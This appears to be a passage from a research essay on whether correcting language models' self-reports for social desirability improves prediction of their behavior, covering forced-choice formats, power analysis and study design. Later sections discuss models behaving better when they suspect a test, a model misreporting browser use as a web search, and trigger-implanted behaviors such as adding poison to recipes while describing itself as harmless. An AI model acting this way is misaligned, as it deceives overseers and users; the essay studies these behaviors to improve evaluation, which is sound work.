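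Bäckström and Björklund had 88 psychology students rewrite questionnaire items in more neutral terms. The new items were less related to social desirability and largely preserved the questionnaire's reliability and its five traits. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2020), a later study, replaced items such as "Like order" with ones such as "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order". The items' average desirability fell from 6.55 to 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral. Such changes can also alter what an item measures, since many people like order without needing it to be happy.

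Only one of these studies bears closely on prediction. *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized* (Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén, 2014) compared an original questionnaire with a neutrally worded version. The two versions predicted three sets of behaviors about equally well. But the participants rated their own behavior, and the original version correlated more strongly with the more desirable behaviors. Some of the original's validity may therefore have come from participants flattering themselves in both the questionnaire and the behavior ratings.

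An invented example shows how this could hide an improvement. Suppose a questionnaire score correlates 0.8 with a trait and 0.4 with self-flattery, which is unrelated to the trait. Self-rated behavior correlates 0.4 with the trait and 0.2 with self-flattery, while observed behavior correlates 0.4 with the trait and 0 with self-flattery. The table shows what happens if neutral wording removes all the self-flattery from the questionnaire score.

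| Criterion | Validity, original wording | Validity, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated behavior | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Observed behavior | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Neutral wording appears to make questions worse at predicting how people rate their own behavior, even though it makes them better at predicting what people do. A format with similar validity for self-rated behavior could therefore still predict observed behavior slightly better, but the similar validity doesn't show that it does.

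In an experiment by Chapala and colleagues that used language models to simulate survey respondents, neutral wording apparently added little to the effect of asking questions in the third person. On four of the ten questions, the researchers had made changes beyond the switch to third person, such as removing evaluative words or relabeling the answers. When they later tested the third-person wording without these changes, it narrowed the average gap between GPT-4.1-mini's answers and real people's by 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the full rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, both versions narrowed the gap by about 0.06.

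The full rewording also transferred poorly to another survey. When GPT-4.1-mini simulated people in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, the rewording reduced desirable answering in all three countries on only two of the eight questions that had a desirable answer.

### Matched pairs for language models

Okada and colleagues built the most careful forced-choice questionnaire for models so far. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 98 statements from a Big Five questionnaire by how desirable each was for an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9. On a separate set of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated 0.95 with people's. An optimization program then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits, whose desirability ratings differed by 0.03 points on average and 0.18 at most. One pair matches "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties", so the respondent has to compare two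 faults.

The models answered on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". To avoid ipsative scores, Okada and colleagues used a statistical model in which each statement has an appeal that depends on the respondent's level of the trait and on how strongly the statement indicates that trait. The answer depends on the difference:

preference for the right-hand statement = (appeal of right − appeal of left) / √2

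The program estimates the trait levels that best explain all 30 answers. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can be compared across respondents.

The nine models, playing 50 personas, answered both the ratings and the matched pairs twice, once honestly and once to make a good impression. Okada and colleagues measured distortion as the average shift between the two sets of scores divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. The shift toward the desirable end was significant in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ratings, but in only 4 with matched pairs. Distortion fell for every model, especially those that had distorted their ratings most. Some models still gave noticeably more desirable answers to the pairs when trying to make a good impression, and larger models did not consistently distort less than smaller ones.

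These results probably make the format look somewhat better than it is. With 50 personas and a correction for multiple comparisons, a shift had to reach roughly 0.5 to count as significant, whereas Okada and colleagues regard only shifts up to 0.2 as negligible. The measure also falls when scores become noisier, because it divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. If the average shift is 0.6, for example, doubling the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.8 reduces the measured distortion from 1.5 to 0.75. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the average honest and faked profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also much closer together with the pairs.

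The pairs made it harder to recover the personality assigned to each persona. For most models, forced-choice scores from the honest condition still correlated at 0.50 or higher with the assigned traits, but ratings often did better. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The researchers recommend ratings when a model has no reason to look good and matched pairs when it does. But the comparison used honest answers, so it doesn't establish that pairs rank the personas more accurately when a model is trying to look good.

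Okada and colleagues also checked the model's answers against its assigned personality, which the prompt described in adjectives, rather than against its behavior. A model can give answers that match a persona without behaving accordingly, as Han and colleagues found with their agreeable persona. Okada and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether forced choice would improve predictions of a model's behavior. Blandfort and Pawar came closer to testing this with their paired situations, because they compared the models' choices with measured misbehavior.

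Someone adapting the questionnaire to models' own traits would also need to match statements by how desirable they are in an AI assistant, preferably one that does the same kind of work as the model. "Do things according to a plan" and "Have a vivid imagination" are equally desirable for an adult in general, but a coding assistant might treat planning as the better answer, much as job applicants favor traits that suit the job.

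### Letting a model decline to choose

Forced choice can also make respondents appear to have preferences when they have none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in 24 language models. They asked each model which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority, and used its answers to rank 16 values. They then gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values behind it, which produced a second ranking. They call the first ranking stated preferences and the second revealed preferences.

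When models had to choose in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models. Allowing "equal" and "it depends" as answers to the abstract questions raised it considerably, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But when the researchers also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models.

Prediction improved because the researchers left every "equal" and "it depends" answer out of the rankings. Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no general preference between privacy and respect. If it has to choose, it may pick whichever is listed first, and that arbitrary choice counts as much as the firm one. If it can answer "it depends", the arbitrary choice drops out of the ranking. The remaining answers then predict its decisions in the dilemmas better, without any gain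 in the model's self-knowledge.

The drop in the other condition has a similar cause. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisions for a stable ranking. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that a model's stated values are unrelated to its choices, nor does the rise to 0.7 prove better self-knowledge.

The higher correlation could still help a developer predict what a model will do when it has to choose. But a deployed model can often ask the user or refuse to decide, and a ranking that omits neutral answers can't predict when the model will do so. The "revealed" preferences are also answers to written dilemmas, not actions with consequences.

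Mahajan and colleagues did not measure social desirability, and a neutral option could even make desirable answering easier. All 16 values sound good, so "it depends" may be the safest way to avoid ranking one below another. Discarding these answers loses information about when a model avoids taking a position. Okada and colleagues' scale handles this better because it scores its midpoint, "about the same".

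Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as a strict set of priorities before it answered the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. A ranking of abstract values may be too general to predict decisions in specific situations. If so, removing social desirability from the ranking would help little.

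## What a null result would show, and what it would not

If a study partials a desirability score out of models' self-reports and the corrected reports predict conduct no better than the raw ones, there are at least four possible reasons. All the models may overstate their good qualities by about the same amount. The desirability scale may fail to measure the overstatement. The correction may remove real differences in conduct along with the overstatement. Finally, the self-reports may contain no information about the particular model. Connelly and Chang tested versions of the first three explanations in people.

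### Telling the explanations apart

If every model overstates its steadiness by the same 15 points, their ranking doesn't change, so partialling has no distortion to remove. Researchers can check this by subtracting each model's measured rate from its reported rate and seeing whether the gaps vary more than measurement error would explain. If the gaps are nearly equal, the raw reports should already rank the models about as well as the noise ceiling allows. Existing self-reports fall far short of that ceiling. Even when Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, the median correlation was only 27 percent of its ceiling. Equal overstatement can't fully explain reports like these.

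If the gaps do vary, the desirability scale may be missing them. Correlating desirability scores with the gaps is a poor check. Raw self-reports follow conduct only weakly, so the gap tends to be largest for models that behave badly, whatever they claim. A scale that measures both exaggeration and good conduct could then look unrelated to the gap. A better check is to change the exaggeration deliberately, by telling models to make a good impression or training them to exaggerate by different amounts. If their desirability scores don't rise accordingly, the null result reflects a problem with the scale and doesn't show that correction fails in general.

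A null result may also occur because the correction removes as much useful information as exaggeration. This is hard to establish from correlations alone. As an earlier example showed, a correlation of about 0.05 between desirability scores and good conduct can be enough to cancel the gain, and detecting one that small with 80 percent power would take about 3,100 independent models. A more practical test compares two desirability scales, one listing virtues that some models have and one listing virtues that no model has. If lost information explains the null result, correcting with the second scale should predict behavior better than correcting with the first.

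Researchers can test whether self-reports contain anything specific to the model by comparing them with predictors that don't use the model's answers about itself. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average behavior of other models had a correlation of 0.53 with a model's behavior across situations. When they controlled for this average, self-reports based on a description had a partial correlation of 0.04 with behavior (interval −0.06 to 0.14). For self-reports based on the exact items, it was 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20), mainly because of the pushback test and DiscrimEval. Self-reports on those two tests may therefore contain a little self-knowledge that a correction could bring out. But the remaining correlation could also reflect general knowledge that the other models lack.

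A null result also means little if models hardly differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know about a particular model with

self-specific share = 1 − (*r*_pool / *c*)²

where *r*_pool is the correlation between the model's behavior and the other models' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r*_pool is 0.60 and *c* is 0.80, the share is 0.44. On reward hacking it was only about 0.10, so even perfect self-knowledge would have added little there.

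Ranking different models requires another baseline, because a forecast about AI assistants in general is the same for every model. If self-reports rank models correctly, they must reflect some difference between the models, but that difference may be public, such as the developer or the model's size. A second model that sees only this public information could make the baseline forecast.

The explanations have different consequences for the three kinds of correction:

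| Reason for the null result | Partialling | Forced choice | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal overstatement | No use; subtract a constant instead | No use, since it gives no level | May correct the level |
| Scale misses the distortion | Needs a better scale | May still help | May still help |
| Scale removes real signal | Needs a purer scale or a weight fitted to conduct | May still help | May still help |
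| Nothing specific to the model | No use | Can improve only a general forecast | Can improve only a general forecast |

### How many models a study needs

With 25 models, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.2, so a study can't distinguish validities of 0.10 and 0.20 by estimating them separately. Comparing raw and corrected scores for the same models is more precise, because much of the chance error affects both correlations. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, simulated ten tests for such comparisons and found that power rises with the correlation between the two predictors. Here, the correction itself determines that correlation:

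correlation between raw and corrected self-reports = √(1 − r_xz²)

The table shows Steiger's test, one of the five that García-Pérez found acceptable, applied to a rise in validity from 0.10 to 0.20. It also shows the correlation between desirability and good conduct needed to produce that rise.

| Raw and corrected reports (*r*) | Self-report and desirability (*r*) | Desirability and conduct (*r*) | Models needed for 80% power | Power with 25 models |
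|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | −0.29 | 80 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 156 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 765 | 8% |
| 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 894 | 7% |

Williams's test, which was slightly more accurate in the simulations, requires about 74 models for the top row and 760 for a correlation of 0.50. A study of eighty models would be large but feasible. However, the top row applies only if the models with the most flattering self-descriptions behave considerably worse. If desirability is unrelated to conduct, which is the textbook case for correction, the same rise requires a much larger overlap between self-reports and desirability, and detecting it requires hundreds of models.

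Researchers sometimes test each correlation against zero instead of testing the difference between the two. With 25 models, a raw correlation of 0.30 is not significant and a corrected one of 0.41 is. But if the raw and corrected scores correlate 0.90, the difference between the two correlations has a *p*-value of about 0.2. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) call it fallacious to infer a difference because only one correlation is significant, and they provide free software, *cocor*, for the proper tests.

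García-Pérez found that none of those tests was robust to every departure from normality, and model self-reports often depart from it by clustering at zero. The tests also don't account for the analyst having estimated the multiplier *b* from the same models. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling the models and redoing the whole correction each time.

### Showing that correction makes no difference

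A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", nearly always because a result was not significant. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter.

Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice, say 0.10 in validity. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that correction raises validity by 0.10 or more and one against a decrease of at least that size. If both tests reject, corrected and uncorrected scores are equivalent for practical purposes. The same conclusion follows if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

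If the raw and corrected scores both have a true validity of 0.10, a study needs about 90 models to have 80 percent power to show that their validities differ by less than 0.10 when the scores correlate 0.95 with each other, and about 850 when they correlate 0.50. With bounds of ±0.05, it needs about 340 and 3,400. Someone who only wants to rule out a useful gain can drop the test for harm, and then needs about 65 and 610 models for the 0.10 bound.

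With 25 models, even an observed difference of zero would have a 90 percent interval of about ±0.11 in the favorable case and ±0.35 in the unfavorable one. In the unfavorable case, the study could not rule out that correction raises validity from 0.10 to 0.40. These intervals are approximations, and *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports that the standard equivalence test for a correlation misses its intended error rate when samples and bounds are small, so researchers should simulate their own design before collecting data.

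Comparing situations within each model can provide more data. Blandfort and Pawar compared self-reports with generic-subject answers, both based on the exact items, and pooled many combinations of model and evaluation. Their 95 percent interval was the estimate plus or minus only about 0.065. A test of a correction on the same data might be about as precise. But they resampled the combinations as if they were independent, although many share an evaluation or use the same model with reasoning on and off, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

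### Why models from one family count for less

The sample sizes above hold only if the models are independent. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes weights. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes are more similar among models with the same provider or base architecture, and among more accurate models even when their providers differ. On one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong.

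Suppose a study tests five models from each of 16 developers, and models from the same developer correlate 0.7 with one another on both self-reports and conduct. The 80 models then provide about as much information on the relation between the two as 27 independent ones:

effective number = 80 / (1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 27

Differences between model families can also create a misleading correlation. If one developer trains its models both to describe themselves modestly and to resist pressure, the whole family may differ from the others on both measures, even though self-reports don't predict which of its models is steadier. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) addresses the same problem in another field by shuffling scores only within each family and checking whether the observed correlation exceeds the shuffled ones. A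 developer with only one model adds nothing to this check, because there are no other scores to swap with. Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers, most of whom contributed one model, and instead recalculated the correlations with each family left out in turn. No correlation of 0.20 or more changed sign.

Asking each model the same question many times makes that model's score more reliable but doesn't increase the number of models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls counting those answers as separate participants "pseudoreplication". It advises researchers with very few independent groups of models to describe those models without generalizing to others.

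### When the model suspects a test

Even a large study can give the wrong answer if models behave differently when they suspect a test. A model that recognizes an evaluation may describe itself favorably and also behave well until the evaluation ends. Desirability scores would then predict behavior during the evaluation, and correcting for them would seem to make predictions worse.

An invented example shows how much the results could differ. Self-reports correlate 0.4 with a model's real steadiness and 0.6 with its tendency to behave better when it suspects a test, and these two traits are unrelated. The desirability scale correlates 0.8 with the tendency and 0 with steadiness. Tested conduct correlates 0.4 with each trait, while deployed conduct correlates 0.4 with steadiness and 0 with the tendency.

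| Criterion | Desirability and conduct (*r*) | Raw validity | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct in a test | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Conduct in deployment | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

A researcher with only the test results would reject a correction that slightly improves predictions of deployed behavior. The test would also make the raw self-reports look much more useful than they are.

Current models show test awareness often enough for this to matter. In Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company reported little about the size or direction of the effect on behavior.

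Test awareness may affect behavior in different directions in different models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened this awareness internally, and safety-related behavior improved in some models and worsened in others. If a model behaves worse in a test because it thinks nothing is at stake, the test could make the correction look better than it is.

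A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make an evaluation misleading when the suspicion comes from cues that exist only in the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a high-stakes task may make a model suspect a test in deployment too, in which case the evaluation still represents deployed behavior fairly well. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect evaluation awareness, so some frontier models may have shown almost no misbehavior because they recognized the tests. Such awareness may also become harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

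*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more realistic criterion. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

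Across 60 comparisons, the simulated and actual rates of misbehavior had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Individual predictions can still be badly wrong. For example, the simulation underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Outside researchers can't use private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats. Simulations based on WildChat were also informative, with an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

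### A decisive study

In a decisive study, researchers would use one set of situations to choose the questions, the desirability scale and the value of *b*, then compare how well raw and corrected self-reports predict behavior in the remaining situations, scoring them only once. Before making that comparison, they would publish their predictions, the smallest gain worth having and the rules for excluding models. They would collect self-reports, desirability scores and behavior in separate conversations, and measure behavior in both ordinary tests and simulated deployment.

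Corrected self-reports would also have to be compared with forecasts that take less work, such as those based on the generic-subject question, other models' answers about themselves, or other models' measured behavior. An outside analyst's predictions are another useful comparison. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models records of their own behavior in other situations, the models' predictions correlated 0.19 with their behavior, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated 0.28. The previous model version's rate of misbehavior is also a strong baseline. Williams and colleagues' simulation did not beat it overall for GPT-5.4, although it did better in most categories where the rate had changed substantially.

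The study should also include models with tendencies the researchers trained into them. According to the summary in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026), *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that models trained on examples of a behavior can sometimes describe that behavior, even though the training data never state it. Later work found this ability severely limited when the behavior appears only under a narrow trigger.

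Kutsyk and Zieliński used seven versions of Qwen3-14B with implanted behaviors and one without. One version replies in French after a rare marker, which is odd but not shameful. Another adds a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. When asked a general question about themselves, such models tend to repeat standard claims about being helpful and harmless. Comparing neutral and shameful behaviors with equally narrow triggers could help distinguish a model that doesn't know about its behavior from one that describes itself too favorably. A model that acknowledges replying in French but denies adding poison probably has some self-knowledge that it isn't reporting.

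Researchers can also detect false confessions when they already know how the models behave. An earlier method for drawing out hidden behavior worked almost perfectly on some of these models and failed completely on others. Where it failed, more than 95 percent of the time the models described behaviors they didn't have. A rewording that produces more admissions could have the same fault, and researchers would not detect it by only counting admissions.

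Researchers could test partialling itself by training many copies of one open model to give in to pushback at different rates and, separately, to exaggerate their steadiness by different amounts. If they assign both at random, the copies can provide a fair test even though they come from one family, and 80 copies of a small model are much easier to obtain than 80 independent frontier models. Because they would know both the true behavior and the distortion, the researchers could check whether the desirability scale detects the distortion and whether removing it improves prediction. Repeating the experiment with several base models would show whether the result generalizes.

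This test needs copies that can report their tendencies. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to choose well, but their self-reports tended to contradict their choices. A 32-billion-parameter model reached a faithfulness score of 0.83 without any training in self-report. An earlier stage of the same model chose almost as well but did not report its preferences faithfully, so it is a useful control. If a correction seems to improve that version's self-reports as much as the faithful version's, it probably isn't recovering self-knowledge.

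Researchers would have to measure the copies' behavior after all training is finished. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own conduct, the training also changed that conduct, so the models' self-descriptions partly reflected their earlier behavior. Training a copy to exaggerate its steadiness could likewise make it steadier. Implanted exaggeration may also be simpler than the kind ordinary training produces. Success with these copies would therefore show that partialling can work when the necessary information is present, but only the comparison with ordinary models can show whether that information is present in their case.
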